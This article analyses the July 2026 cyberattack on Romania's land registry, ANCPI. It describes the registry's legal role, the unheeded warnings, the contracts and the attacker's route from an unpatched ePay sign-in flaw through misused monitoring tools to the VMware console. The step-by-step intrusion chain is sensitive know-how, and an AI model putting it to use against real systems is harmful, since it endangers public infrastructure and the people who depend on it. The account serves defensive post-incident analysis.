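# The July 2026 cyberattack on Romania's land registry

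## What the land registry is and what was said to have happened to it

On 14 July 2026 Romania's National Agency for Cadastre and Land Registration (ANCPI) lost the use of its computer systems, and property sales across the country stopped for almost a month. The agency first reported a "major technical incident" and then confirmed a cyberattack, according to Help Net Security's *Romania’s land registry hit by cyber attack, data allegedly for sale* (2026). Investigators at Romania's National Cyber Security Directorate (DNSC) found that the attacker had deleted roughly 100 of the agency's 1,083 virtual machines. They thought it unlikely that the attacker held data from the central databases, which contain the property records. The IT consultant Hulea summarises their interim report in *The ANCPI attack* (2026). Soon after the attack, newsletters and technology magazines carried a more drastic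 account, in which a hacker had erased the whole registry after a failed attempt at extortion. It appears in *Hekerji izbrisali zemljiško knjigo, trg nepremičnin obstal* (2026), from Slovenia's Monitor, and in *Un pirate revendique l'effacement de l'intégralité de la base de données* (2026), on the French site Developpez, which adds that the attacker entered with valid credentials.

### The agency and its two records

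ANCPI is Romania's sole authority for mapping, cadastre and land registration. It answers to the government, under the coordination of the development ministry. It has 42 regional offices, one for each county and one for Bucharest, with 178 local land book offices beneath them. ANCPI's *Developing a modern system for cadastre and land registration* (2022), a presentation for its European counterparts, reported that the agency received 17,000 requests a day and that the country had about 40 million land parcels. By then the agency had some 3,000 full-time staff and provided 92 per cent of its services online and the rest over the counter.

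The agency keeps two kinds of record, which Romanian law treats as halves of one system. Article 1 of the Romanian Parliament's *Legea cadastrului și a publicității imobiliare nr. 7/1996* (1996), the law on cadastre and land registration, defines both. The cadastre is the technical record, which identifies, measures and describes each property and shows it on maps and plans. The land book is the legal record, which also describes the property but mainly records the rights people hold over it. *Legal effects of Registration*, from the European Land Registry Association (ELRA), lists what each half contains for Romania. The technical half contains the cadastral number, the boundary coordinates, the area and the type of land use. The legal half covers ownership, mortgages and their order of priority, rights of way and of use, and notes of such things as insolvency or seizure by creditors.

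Each property has its own cadastral number and its own land book, so "land book" can mean either the whole legal record or the file on one property. The cadastral number links the database of maps to the database of text, as ELRA's *How to get the Information* explains.

Neither record covers the whole country. Many properties enter the system only when an owner asks, usually in order to sell. ANCPI also runs a systematic registration programme, in which surveyors work through entire localities. By mid-2022 they had finished 133 of 3,181. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *Registrele funciare în țările UE*, last updated in August 2025, older paper land books are still in use while the agency converts them to electronic form.

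ANCPI's staff work with both records through one application, e-Terra, as do notaries, surveyors, bailiffs and court experts outside the agency. ANCPI's *Servicii mentenanță software* (2026), the specification for a maintenance contract that predates the attack, describes a fully digital process. A surveyor or notary files a request online, inspectors and registrars handle it in e-Terra, and an official approves it with a digital signature. The agency calls the system critical to the country's property dealings. Several smaller systems accompany it, including a store of scanned land books, a register of street names, a public map portal and an online shop.

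ePay is the agency's online shop for land register information. Legalmondo's *How to Find Real Estate and Land Register Information in Romania* (2024) explains that members of the public can open an account there or go to a counter. Unlike the agency's internal systems, ePay has to be reachable from the open internet, because it is meant for anyone with a browser.

### How a flat changes hands

Suppose a couple want to buy a flat with a bank loan. They first check who owns it and whether it is mortgaged or subject to a lawsuit by requesting a land book extract for information, which anyone may do without giving a reason. The extract has no period of validity because it shows the legal position only at the time it is issued, and the owner could mortgage the flat the next morning. At this stage the couple may sign a preliminary contract with the seller, which for a finished flat requires neither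 a notary nor an extract.

For the sale itself, the buyers need a notary, who needs a different document called the extract for authentication. Only notaries can request it. When the registry issues one, it blocks the flat's cadastral number for ten working days. Meanwhile, other people can still obtain extracts for information and certified copies, but each carries a note naming the notary who has a transaction under way. The block protects the buyers against a seller who tries to sell or mortgage the same flat twice in one week. The notary can lift it early if the deal falls through, or once the parties have signed.

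Article 35 of Law 7/1996 obliges a notary to request the extract before authenticating any deed that transfers or creates a right in real estate, according to *The cyberattack on ANCPI* (Ispas, Ionescu and Bănică, 2026), a commentary by lawyers at the firm Filip & Company. Drawing up a transfer without the extract is an administrative offence. The parties also need the notary, because a sale of real estate is valid only in authentic form, meaning a deed that a notary has drawn up and certified. Without the registry, the notary cannot get the extract and will not authenticate the deed, so the property is not transferred to the buyer.

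After the parties sign, the notary archives the original paper deed and a duplicate goes to the registry. A registrar then enters the new owners in the land book. According to ELRA's *Specific registrations*, the entry records the type of right, the date and number of the deed, the name and personal code of each owner, their shares, their matrimonial regime and the price.

The bank's mortgage also requires a notarial deed, and therefore an extract for authentication. Without the deed, the mortgage is void. The registrar enters the lender's name, the amount of the debt and any ban in the contract on selling the flat or mortgaging it again. According to ELRA, Romanian banks in practice refuse to take a mortgage on a property that is not in the land book.

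An outage at the registry therefore affects almost every stage of a property purchase. The law required a digital product that only the agency could supply. The Record's *Romania races to restore land registry after cyberattack disrupts property market* reported that in July 2026 the agency could not issue extracts, register new transactions or process pending applications.

### What registration does in law

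Whether erasing the land book would also have erased people's ownership depends on whether Romanian law requires registration for ownership. On its face, the Civil Code, in force since October 2011, does require it. Under article 885, a buyer acquires ownership only by entering it in the land book, and this applies between buyer and seller as well as against third parties. Lawyers call this the constitutive effect of registration.

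But the rule does not yet apply everywhere. Article 56 of Law 71/2011, which put the Code into effect, postponed it in each locality until surveyors complete the cadastre there and the registry opens the land books. Until then, as ELRA explains, ownership passes between the parties when they sign before the notary, and the entry in the land book only makes the new right effective against third parties. Because so few localities were finished in 2022, this interim rule governed most of the country, and Chambers' *Real Estate 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners, still describes it as current.

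As a result, the person named in the land book may not be the owner. Mondaq's *How effective is the Romanian land book in safeguarding title* gives the example of inherited land, where it is not unusual for the dead owner to still be on record. The heirs still own the land, but they must update the record before they can sell it.

Registration still matters, because a buyer who does not register has a valid claim against the seller but cannot rely on the purchase against third parties, such as another buyer from the same seller who did register. The Code also protects people who rely on the register. Under article 901, someone who pays for a right in good faith and registers it can keep it under certain conditions.

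It seems, then, that even the complete loss of the land book would not have taken anyone's home away in most of Romania. The notary's deed made the buyer an owner, and the original is on paper in an archive that no intruder in ANCPI's network could reach. According to Ispas and colleagues, the National Union of Notaries Public made much the same point during the outage to calm the public. But owners would have lost the means of proving their right to strangers, the order in which mortgages rank, and, for the time being, any way to sell. The position is less clear in the localities with a finished cadastre, where the entry itself creates the right. In any case, rebuilding the entries for some 40 million parcels from notaries' archives, court files and inheritance certificates would have been an enormous task.

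### The machines behind the registry

Credentials are a user name and password, or any other secret used to sign in, such as a key that one program presents to another. A system that checks only a password cannot distinguish the rightful holder from someone who bought it. Many organisations therefore use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code on the user's phone. A report that an attacker used valid credentials explains one successful sign-in, but not whose account it was, how the attacker obtained the credentials or how much of the network they gave access to.

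Large organisations seldom give each program its own physical computer. They use virtual machines, which are computers that exist as software. Each has its own operating system and behaves like a separate computer, but many of them share one physical server, and each is stored as a set of files on a disk. ANCPI uses products of the American company VMware for this. Administrators manage all the virtual machines from a virtualisation console, here VMware vCenter, where they can start, copy or delete any of them. This saves a lot of work but concentrates the risk, because someone with an administrator's powers in the console can destroy a machine by deleting its files, without needing its password.

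Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that only the holder of a secret key can restore them. The attacker then offers to sell the key. Encryption is in principle reversible but deletion mostly is not, so an attacker who deletes files gives up the chance to sell them back, unless the attacker has kept a copy. In double extortion, the attacker locks the systems and also takes data out of the network, then threatens to publish or sell it. A victim with good backups can rebuild the systems without paying, but backups don't prevent the attacker from releasing the stolen data. DNSC classed the ANCPI attack as double extortion, according to Hulea.

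How well a victim recovers depends largely on where the backups are. An online backup sits on storage connected to the same network. It is quick to make and restore, but an intruder with administrator's rights can delete it along with everything else. An offline backup, such as tapes in another building, is out of reach of anyone inside the network. It is slower to use and usually somewhat older, so restoring from it may lose the latest entries. Hulea recommends the common "3-2-1" practice of keeping three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy elsewhere. Reports on the Romanian attack mention both kinds of backup. Bursa's *Government "cosmeticizes” the IT disaster at the Cadastre* (2026) reports from the DNSC findings that the attacker deleted backup files as well as virtual machines. The agency said that it held offline copies at several locations, according to bne IntelliNews' *Cyberattack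 cripples Romania's land registry, freezing property market before VAT deadline* (2026).

Judging the reports depends mostly on distinguishing an application from its database. e-Terra is an application: it provides the screens, the forms and the rules for who may do what. The land registry entries are in central databases, which run on Oracle Exadata, equipment built specially for databases. ANCPI lists the application servers and the Oracle database as separate components. When a notary opens a land book, the notary's computer contacts an application server, which fetches the entries from the database and displays them. If someone deletes the application servers, the entries remain in the database, but nobody can read or add to them until engineers rebuild the servers. If someone deletes the database, the application may still work but has no entries to display. In either case the notary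 gets no extract and cannot tell from the screen which has happened.

An intruder can also copy or change entries without causing an outage. For a land registry, a changed entry is arguably worse than a missing one, because people notice a missing entry and go to the backups, but may not notice a false owner or a deleted mortgage before the property is next sold. ANCPI's plan for reopening therefore included an integrity check of its systems before any service came back, The Record reported, even though the agency was already saying its databases had not been compromised.

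## 2021 to June 2026: warnings, old software and leaked passwords

Anton Rog heads the National Cyberint Centre, the cybersecurity arm of the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI). According to Agerpres' *Parliament/IT committee hearings* (2026), he told Parliament's information technology committees after the attack that the centre had found "compromises and critical vulnerabilities" at ANCPI as early as 2021. He said the centre had informed the prime minister at the time and the leaders of the development ministry and ANCPI, but SRI's records contained no official response from the agency.

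A vulnerability is a weakness that an intruder could use, such as a flaw in a program, while a compromise means that an intruder has already got in. If Rog meant "compromise" in its usual sense, the attacker of July 2026 was not the first to enter ANCPI's systems. Agerpres gives no details of the earlier intrusion, so it is unclear how far it went or whether the agency cleaned up after it.

### The warnings

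Rog also said that the centre sent 1,304 notifications about technical, procedural or human weaknesses to institutions across the government sector between 2021 and 2026, including 233 in 2025. Agerpres gives no separate figure for ANCPI. The average is roughly 230 a year, so 2025 seems to have been an ordinary year. DNSC, the civilian authority, had separately notified 2,400 public institutions of more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, or about 17 each.

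ANCPI was therefore one of many institutions that received warnings. Radu Mihaiu, who chairs the IT committee in the Chamber of Deputies, concluded that more than a hundred institutions could find themselves in ANCPI's position at any time. The totals count only the warnings that the two bodies sent, and the hearing produced no figures on how many recipients repaired anything.

The account of the 2021 warning comes from Rog, whose centre has an interest in having given one. But two senior ANCPI officials spoke at the same hearing, and Agerpres reports no denial from either. The agency could have fixed a flaw without replying to the warning, but the condition of its systems in 2026 suggests that it did not fix enough. Rog spoke of systems that had gone several years without updates. Bursa, citing DNSC's findings, reports that some of the agency's firewalls, which filter traffic into and out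 of a network, were too old to receive security updates.

Old software becomes more dangerous over time, even if nobody changes it. When a manufacturer publishes a fix for a flaw, attackers also learn that the flaw exists, and they can often work out from the fix how to exploit it. Organisations that haven't installed the fix are then at greater risk than before. Once a manufacturer stops supporting a product, it usually doesn't fix any flaws that attackers find later.

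At least one of the flaws behind the July attack had been known since 2021, according to Pană (2026), *Atacul de la ANCPI a exploatat o vulnerabilitate cunoscută din 2021*, which draws on the chronology given to Parliament. The centre's first warning dates from the same year, but Rog's testimony, as Agerpres reports it, does not establish that the warning named this flaw.

There may also have been a more recent warning. According to Hulea's *ANCPI cyberattack (2026)*, a timeline of the first week, DNSC's director, Dan Cîmpean, said in July 2026 that the attackers had used known flaws that were the subject of recent notifications. The timeline doesn't specify who received those notifications. If ANCPI did, leaving the flaws unfixed would be harder to excuse than silence over a letter from 2021. Who should have acted became a political dispute after the attack.

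### Earlier attacks on Romanian institutions

The authorities also had experience of large attacks. DNSC's *Raport anual 2024* (2026) describes two major incidents at the start of 2024, one at the Chamber of Deputies and one in the health sector and its IT supply chain, both within two weeks. DNSC handled 101 ransomware attacks that year, according to Informat.ro's *DNSC handled 101 ransomware attacks in 2024 affecting hospitals and city halls*. An attack on one software company affected 26 hospitals. Another, on the electricity group Electrica, compromised 800 servers and 4,000 workstations. DNSC concluded from the events of early 2024 that it and its partners could cope with at least one major attack a week, but their ability to respond has little bearing on how well institutions could prevent attacks.

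The closest precedent was a ransomware attack on Apele Române, the national water administration, seven months before the attack on ANCPI. DNSC learned of it on 20 December 2025. DNSC (2025) announced the next day that the attackers had compromised about 1,000 systems at the administration and at 10 of its 11 regional basin administrations. The systems included mapping, database, email and web servers, as well as Windows workstations. The attackers locked the files with BitLocker, a legitimate Windows encryption tool, and left a note demanding that the victims contact them within seven days. DNSC repeated its standing advice to victims not to contact or negotiate with attackers.

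The dams kept working because the attack had not affected the computers that control physical equipment, and staff on site operated the structures on spoken instructions from dispatchers. ANCPI had no comparable fallback, since notaries could not authenticate a sale without its extracts. An attack of similar size could therefore harm the registry's daily work much more than this one had harmed the water administration's.

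DNSC also disclosed that the water administration was outside the national system for protecting critical IT infrastructure, which the National Cyberint Centre operates, though work to bring it in had begun. DNSC did not name the other institutions outside the system, so it is unclear from the announcement whether ANCPI was covered. But by the end of 2025 the authorities knew that an attacker had disabled about a thousand machines at a large public body and that the national system did not cover every institution.

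The state was also spending money on cybersecurity. SRI's *Anunt initiere proiect apt av* announces a 295.8 million lei project, three quarters of it funded with European money, to develop security tools and make public infrastructure more resistant to cyberattacks. The project runs from March 2025 to March 2028 and was less than halfway through when ANCPI lost its systems. ANCPI itself spent hundreds of times less on protection.

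### What ANCPI paid for

The Bucharest firm IT About IT supplied ANCPI's protection service. It reportedly had two employees and had earlier worked for the water administration. Both claims appear in *Кадастр по-румынски* (Antipov, 2026), which summarises a text by the notary Ana Stan that circulated among notaries. Stan drew on an investigation published by the news site Public Record on 17 July 2026. ANCPI had its own IT department in addition to the contractor, though it is unclear how many people there worked on security. The fact that both institutions used the firm is also weak evidence against it, because its job at ANCPI was narrow.

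ANCPI's *Servicii de protecție împotriva atacurilor cibernetice și a virușilor informatici* (2026), an official award notice, describes that job. The firm had to update the security software the agency already owned, including its signatures, the patterns it uses to recognise known malicious files. It also had to provide technical support, pass on knowledge where necessary, and check periodically that the software was working. The service covered the headquarters, the regional offices and the national mapping centre. Two firms bid, and price was the only criterion. Antipov, again at second hand, reports that the technical specification did not mention backups. The description in the notice does not mention them either.

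The agency bought the service under a framework agreement, which fixes the terms and a maximum sum while the buyer orders through shorter contracts. ANCPI signed it on 13 December 2023, with a ceiling of 1,481,760 lei before VAT over four years. The ceiling allowed for 4,500 users, or 6.86 lei per user per month. The agency paid 26,068 lei a month, exactly the price for 3,800 users. At the August 2026 exchange rate, that is about $5,800 a month, or $1.50 per user. The ceiling for the whole agreement converts to roughly $330,000, not the $85,000 or so that Antipov gives.

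Bursa reports that the last security contract was allegedly signed on 30 April 2026, less than three months before the attack. It was probably just another order for the same service. By early April the agency had placed orders worth 729,904 lei, or 28 monthly fees. BidsFactory's *Default lot* (2026), a copy of an official notice published on 15 May, gives a total of 808,108 lei, mislabelled as euros. The difference is 78,204 lei, exactly three monthly fees. If those were for May, June and July, the service was still running on the day of the attack. The earlier orders would then cover every month from January 2024, although in early 2026 the agency was ordering one month at a time.

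The value of the 2019 agreement can be traced only to a newspaper report. Bursa puts it at almost 950,000 lei and credits "the press", while Hulea names the business daily Ziarul Financiar. Hulea also repeats the daily's total of about 2.5 million lei for the two agreements. That total includes the full ceiling of the second agreement, but ANCPI had ordered only a little over half of that amount by the time of the attack.

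Maintenance of e-Terra cost far more. Bursa, again citing other press reports, puts the maintenance contract at 15.77 million lei and names Wing Leading Edge as the supplier. BidsFactory's *Framework Agreement for Corrective and Evolutionary Maintenance Services* (2025) lists a 48-month agreement between ANCPI and the same firm, covering repairs, upkeep and up to 3,000 person-days of further development. The notice does not name e-Terra, but this is very likely the same contract. ANCPI had awarded 8.07 million lei under it by March 2025 and, according to a later notice on BidsFactory, 11.24 million by May 2026.

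| Contract | Supplier | Sum in lei | Source of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection, 2019 | IT About IT | almost 950,000 | Ziarul Financiar, through Hulea |
| Protection, December 2023 | IT About IT | up to 1,481,760 over four years | ANCPI |
| Protection, order of 30 April 2026 | IT About IT | 78,204 | Inferred from the totals in two notices |
| e-Terra maintenance | Wing Leading Edge | 15.77 million | Press reports, through Bursa |

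It is unclear from these contracts who had to update everything else, such as the firewalls, the virtualisation console and ePay's sign-in service. IT About IT looked after the security software. BidsFactory's summary of the maintenance agreement refers to IT systems "and related infrastructure", so some of the work may have fallen to Wing Leading Edge. Mihaiu said after the hearing that some components had no maintenance contract. In July, Bursa asked who was contractually responsible for updating the vulnerable parts, and complained that the government had not answered this in its statement on the attack.

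### The reported 0.2 per cent

The law firm CMS (2026) wrote that ANCPI had spent only around 0.2 per cent of its IT budget on security over the past 20 years. CMS attributed this to "reports by security researchers" without naming the researchers or the reports, and the figure has no other traceable source.

The contracts allow a rough check of the 0.2 per cent figure. ANCPI's protection service cost about 313,000 lei a year. For that to be 0.2 per cent of the IT budget, the budget would have to be around 156 million lei a year, some forty times the average annual value of the e-Terra maintenance contract. That is possible in a year with large equipment purchases, but seems high for a normal year. The check is inconclusive because the claim covers 20 years, and the agency may have spent almost nothing on security in the early ones, but it may also have had security costs outside these contracts,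 such as salaries and firewalls, which would raise the share.

There are other reasons for caution about the 0.2 per cent figure. CMS's article is mainly about Austria's new cybersecurity law and the firm's advice on it. The article also repeats the account in which an attacker with valid credentials deleted key data sets, and it lists "disabled firewalls" among the causes, whereas DNSC found firewalls running on outdated versions. The official notices alone show that ANCPI spent little on its protection service, but the 0.2 per cent figure is best treated as hearsay until someone produces the calculation.

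### Passwords already in circulation

Thousands of passwords belonging to ANCPI employees and users of the agency's applications were on the internet before the attack, according to Filip (2026) in *Atacul cibernetic care a blocat o lună piața imobiliară din România*, a HotNews investigation published on 18 August 2026. Filip listed notaries, lawyers, engineers and public officials among the passwords' owners.

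ANCPI replied ten days later. It said it could neither confirm nor deny the findings and referred to "additional security risks", according to Filip (2026), *ANCPI invocă „riscuri suplimentare de securitate”. La ce se referă*. Little can be concluded from this reply, because ANCPI would have had good reason not to reveal which passwords were genuine if it had checked them, but could have said the same without checking.

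Criminals usually obtain such passwords through malicious software, phishing (tricking people into giving their passwords away) or hacking, and then sell and swap them on a massive scale, according to DIVD's *How we deal with leaked credentials*. DIVD, a Dutch non-profit that warns the victims, dealt with 386 stolen credentials in its first case, in 2020, and far more in later ones. According to HEROIC's *Breach Intelligence Report 15 Jul 2026* (2026), the malicious software gets onto a device when someone opens an infected attachment, installs a fake update or visits a compromised website. It then records the logins on the device and sends them to the attacker. Criminals package the results, known as stealer logs, and share them in private Telegram channels and on dark web markets, which are reachable only with special software.

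In such cases, the password is stolen from the user's own computer, so a notary with an infected office computer can lose an e-Terra password even if ANCPI's servers are secure. Thousands of exposed passwords are also less surprising for a service as large as ePay, which DNSC later estimated had about two million user records. HotNews's findings are therefore weak evidence that anyone had broken into ANCPI before July 2026. They do more to show that the agency needed multi-factor authentication, which would have made most of the stolen passwords useless.

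The harm a stolen password can do depends on whose it is. A thief with a surveyor's password might file a false request in e-Terra, but an official would still have to approve it. A notary's password might be enough to request extracts and block properties. Deleting a server would normally take an administrator's password. A stolen administrator password was a particular risk at ANCPI, where staff used the same one for several accounts, as DNSC's deputy director, Ionuț-Andrei Iacoboaei, told the committees.

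Nobody has shown that the attacker used any of the passwords that HotNews found. The best evidence for it is Cîmpean's remark in July, reported by Hulea, that the attackers had combined known flaws with credentials exposed online. Cîmpean did not say whose credentials these were, and Hulea notes that the investigation was still under way. However, according to Bursa's summary of DNSC's interim report, the attacker probably came in through a flaw in ePay's sign-in service and decrypted administrators' credentials once inside, which would have required no leaked password. Bursa also reports that ANCPI kept logs for only seven minutes, so a sign-in with a stolen password could have left no trace.

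## 10 to 14 July 2026: how the attacker got in and took control

The attacker entered ANCPI's network on Friday 10 July 2026 through the sign-in service of ePay, the agency's online shop. By Monday 13 July the attacker had administrator control of the virtualisation console and was encrypting servers and deleting virtual machines. DNSC set out this sequence in its interim report of 22 July, which attributes the attack to ByteToBreach, the online name of a seller of stolen data. Hulea and Bursa have summarised the report, but the fullest chronology comes from Rescana (2026), a company that sells software for tracking suppliers' security. The summaries agree on how the attack began and ended, but Hulea's skips the weekend, so the evidence for those two days comes mainly from Rescana and, to a lesser extent, from Bursa.

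DNSC does not seem to have changed its account much since July. When the news site G4Media wrote about the incident again on 2 September, DNSC said the article added nothing to what the authorities had documented or what was already circulating online, according to Curierul Național's *DNSC face precizări privind informațiile apărute în spațiul public* (2026).

### Friday: the sign-in service

A sign-in service checks user names and passwords for other programs. ANCPI used one called OpenAM, also known by the company name ForgeRock, for ePay. Such a service has to process requests from people it has not yet identified, so a flaw in it can let in someone who has no account.

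According to Bursa, DNSC timed the first entry at 15:23:57 and thought the attacker probably got in through the sign-in service. Rescana identifies the main flaw as one published in 2021. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, issued an alert in July 2021 about attacks on it, and lists it in a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. ANCPI therefore had about five years to install the fix.

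An update would have closed this way in. The attacker could still have looked for another flaw in ePay, but a flaw in CISA's catalogue is likely to be among the first that an intruder tries. The update would have had to come before the break-in, because the attacker later placed a hidden page on the server to accept commands from outside, and fixing the original flaw on Saturday would not have removed that page.

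It is unclear which published flaws the attacker used. Rescana reports that DNSC paired the 2021 flaw with one from 2024, which the American national vulnerability database assigns to a different product, GeoServer. GeoServer publishes maps on the web and does not handle sign-ins. Rescana calls the pairing a citation anomaly and advises organisations to check for the GeoServer flaw separately. DNSC may have given the wrong number. Alternatively, because ANCPI runs a public map portal, it may have had GeoServer somewhere in its network and the attacker may have used it, but none of the summaries describes such a step. Rescana also gives no version number for ANCPI's copy of OpenAM, which would have helped to confirm that the 2021 flaw was present. These gaps matter little for the overall account, because the 2021 flaw would have been enough to let the attacker in.

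The missing records are a bigger problem. ANCPI had a web application firewall, which inspects requests to a website, in front of ePay. It kept its logs for about seven minutes, according to Hulea and *Raport DNSC după atacul cibernetic la Cadastru*, an article in the regional newspaper Actualitatea prahoveană. Rescana gives the same figure, but applies it to the agency's network firewall in one place and to the web application firewall in another. The web application firewall therefore discarded its record of the break-in about seven minutes after it happened, and staff noticed nothing until Tuesday.

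Longer logs would have shown investigators what the attacker sent to the sign-in service, where the requests came from and whether anyone had made similar requests before, though they would not have kept the attacker out. DNSC gives the time of the entry to the second, so the investigators presumably found it in another record, such as one on the sign-in server itself. But 10 July is the date of the earliest entry they could establish, and with so few records they would have had difficulty ruling out an earlier one.

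### Saturday: the application server

ePay ran on IBM WebSphere, an application server. Application servers often have a separate management interface that administrators use to measure performance and change settings while the application is running. The attacker reached this interface on Saturday 11 July, according to Rescana's chronology. Bursa reports that it required no sign-in and that the attacker could use it to run programs on the server.

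This weakness was in the server's configuration. A fully updated application server would have been just as open if its management interface accepted commands from anyone who could connect. ANCPI could have required a password for the interface or allowed connections only from the administrators' own computers. Either measure would have forced the attacker to find another way from the sign-in service to the application server.

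Bursa reports that the attacker then decrypted administrators' credentials. This was possible because a server that has to sign in to other systems by itself, such as a database, needs the actual password, so it stores the password in encrypted form and usually has the key as well. An intruder who controls the server can often get both and decrypt the password. A website that only has to check visitors' passwords can instead store each one as a hash, a scrambled form that nobody can directly turn back into the original.

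Organisations can reduce this kind of storage but find it hard to avoid altogether, so it matters what each stored password gives access to. Stealing the password to an account that can only read the shop's product list does little harm. According to DNSC, ANCPI used the same administrative credentials on multiple devices and services. Agerpres reported that Anton Rog of the National Cyberint Centre told Parliament the passwords were also weak and that staff had reused them over long periods, including for administrator accounts. Using different passwords for different systems would not have prevented the theft on Saturday, but it would have made the stolen credentials much less useful on Sunday and Monday.

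Network separation would also have limited the damage at this point. Organisations commonly put internet-facing systems in a separate zone, often called a DMZ. A firewall between this zone and the internal systems allows only the connections that the public service needs. An intruder who takes over the shop then controls it and its sign-in service, but cannot freely explore the rest of the network. DNSC recommended such a zone to ANCPI after the attack. According to the report, as quoted by Bursa, the internal network was "almost" unsegmented. Rog also described permissive access rules inside it.

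### Sunday: the source code and the monitoring tools

On Sunday 12 July the attacker broke into ANCPI's GitLab server, where developers kept the source code (the text programmers write to build a program) of the agency's applications. The attacker again used a flaw that was catalogued in 2021 and that ANCPI had not patched. This flaw is also in CISA's catalogue.

An intruder inside a network can reach internal servers, which administrators sometimes give a low priority for updates because outsiders cannot reach them. At ANCPI, the intruder had been inside since Friday. An update would have closed this route into the source code, but someone with the right administrator's password could still have signed in.

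The source-code server held code that was valuable to a thief, but it also seems to have given the attacker a password that worked on other systems. Rescana recommends banning the use of the same password for GitLab, the virtualisation console and Kerberos, the system that many networks use to confirm users' identities when they move from one service to another. This implies that a password from the source-code server also worked for the general network sign-in and the console, though Rescana does not describe the individual accounts.

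The attacker also took over two monitoring tools, Zabbix and FortiSIEM, on Sunday. Zabbix checks whether servers are running properly. It can also run short programs on the machines it monitors, for example to restart a service that has stopped. The attacker used this function to gain remote control. FortiSIEM collects logs from across a network and searches them for signs of an intrusion. It needs credentials for the devices it collects logs from, and the attacker obtained credentials from its store.

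ANCPI therefore already owned a system for detecting intruders, and the attacker used it to get further into the network. None of the summaries mentions an alarm from it, and it is unclear whether the system raised none or nobody was there to respond on a Sunday. According to Hulea, DNSC recommended central monitoring with logs from the virtualisation servers, domain controllers, firewalls and other servers, which suggests that ANCPI had not connected all of these.

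Updates would probably not have helped with the monitoring tools, since Rescana describes the misuse of ordinary functions and names no flaw in either product. It recommends restricting what Zabbix can run and not storing passwords in a form that an intruder can decrypt. The second recommendation is hard to follow completely, for the same reason as on the application server. A more practical measure is to give a monitoring tool its own accounts, which can read logs but change nothing. An intruder who stole those credentials would learn a lot about the network but could not use them to control it.

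During the weekend the attacker also installed a remote-control program and disguised it as a standard Linux service that records system activity. A second program relayed the attacker's connections through machines inside the network, so the traffic would have looked internal to other servers. Both programs are openly available, and professional security testers also use them.

Protection software on the servers would have had a fair chance of detecting this. The more advanced products look for known malicious files and also monitor how programs behave, so they can react when, say, a supposed logging service starts accepting commands from abroad. ANCPI had Bitdefender, but only on employees' workstations, not on the critical servers that DNSC analysed. This fits the protection contract, under which ANCPI paid by the number of users. The software might still have failed, because a capable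 attacker can alter a well-known program to evade detection, but an alarm on Sunday would have come before the attacker destroyed anything.

### Monday: the virtualisation console

On Monday 13 July, the attacker used genuine administrator credentials to sign in to VMware vCenter from the virtual machine that ran ePay.

The source of those credentials is unclear. Bursa reports that the attacker decrypted administrators' credentials on ePay's application server and then used that server to reach the virtualisation system. Rescana's chronology places GitLab and the monitoring tools between the two. Both accounts could be right, since an attacker may collect passwords from several machines and try them all. DNSC's list of techniques, which Rescana reproduces, includes theft of stored passwords and "brute force", which covers guessing passwords and working them out from hashes. If administrators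 reuse a password, investigators may never find out which copy the intruder used.

In its first assessment, on 20 July, Rescana stressed reused passwords and the destruction of systems. After DNSC's report, it concluded that the attacker had got in through a published flaw and then used valid accounts to reach the console.

DNSC found that ANCPI had no multi-factor authentication on privileged accounts, those with an administrator's powers. With it, the attacker would have needed the administrator's phone, or some way to trick its owner, as well as the stolen password. This was probably the most damaging omission, because the console controlled nearly everything else.

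Network separation would have helped here too, because an online shop's server has no ordinary reason to connect to the console that manages all the other machines. A firewall between the two could have blocked the attempt, and even a rule that reported such connections would have produced a clear warning. Hulea describes the sign-in from ePay's machine to the console as an obvious sign of an intruder moving through the network.

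ANCPI's console ran vCenter 6.0, which VMware no longer supported. A second factor might therefore not have been enough, since the attacker could have looked for a published flaw in the console that allowed entry without signing in. The summaries do not report that the attacker did this. But according to Hulea, the attacker did exploit weaknesses in the physical servers under the console to take direct control of them, so password theft was not the only method used on Monday.

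The attacker used the console to list all 1,083 virtual machines. One was a domain controller, the server that holds a network's accounts and access rights. Someone who controls the storage can copy that server's files and study them elsewhere. DNSC found a command for transferring the domain controller to an outside server.

### Encryption and deletion

Also on Monday, the attacker ran an encryption program on several physical servers and deleted roughly 100 virtual machines, along with backup files. TLPBLACK's *Technical analysis of bytetocrypt* (2026), from a team that responds to such incidents, found the program fairly basic, with no special functions for virtual machines. The program encrypted whatever was in the folder where the operator ran it, and it harmed virtual machines only because the operator had full rights on the servers that stored their files. TLPBLACK had seen other groups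 work in the same way in 2026.

Protection software inside the virtual machines would have been of little use by then, because it cannot normally detect what happens to the machines' files on the host server. It would have been valuable on Saturday and Sunday, when the attacker was still moving between machines.

The remaining safeguard at this stage was a backup that the attacker could not delete. Such a backup can be kept offline, or it can be immutable, meaning that it stays on the network but the storage system prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or erasing it for a set period. Hulea lists both kinds among the lessons of the attack. They were especially important because neither DNSC nor anyone who publishes decryption tools had one that could reverse the encryption.

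### The 86 hours

The attacker first got in at 15:23:57 on 10 July, and ANCPI's staff detected the intrusion at 05:45 on 14 July, 86 hours and 21 minutes later. This agrees with DNSC's figure of more than 86 hours.

Rescana labels both times as UTC, which is three hours behind Romanian summer time. If that is right, the attacker entered at 18:23 on Friday in Bucharest, and staff noticed at 8:45 on Tuesday, around the start of the working day. Bursa gives the same times without a time zone. If they are local times, staff noticed at 5:45, before most offices open, perhaps through someone on night duty. The interval is the same either way, as long as both times are in the same time zone.

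The 86 hours included a weekend, and Monday was the only full working day between the entry and its detection. That makes it less surprising that no employee noticed anything odd. But ANCPI's systems were open to the internet all weekend, so the attacker could keep working. By Rescana's dates, the attacker did not encrypt or delete anything before Monday. For at least 53 hours after the entry, on either reading of the clock, an alarm and someone to act on it could have prevented the destruction.

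The date of detection is disputed. According to Bursa, DNSC recorded that ANCPI had notified it on 14 July of an incident "detected on July 13, 2026". But in DNSC's own timeline, staff detected the incident at 05:45 on 14 July, the date the government also gave. Bursa treats the government's date as an attempt to make the case look better. This seems unfair, since the date matches DNSC's timeline and only ANCPI's notification differs. Bursa's complaint that the government left out the entry on 10 July is stronger.

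Time zones cannot explain the difference, because 05:45 falls on 14 July in both UTC and Romanian time. ANCPI may have given the date the damage began, or someone may have seen machines failing on Monday without realising it was an attack. If staff did detect the attack on 13 July, the attacker had been inside for between 53 and 84 hours, allowing for the uncertainty about the clock. More importantly, staff might have had a chance to disconnect the console while the attacker was still deleting machines, but it is impossible to tell without the hour of the deletions or of the supposed first detection.

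### How complex the attack was

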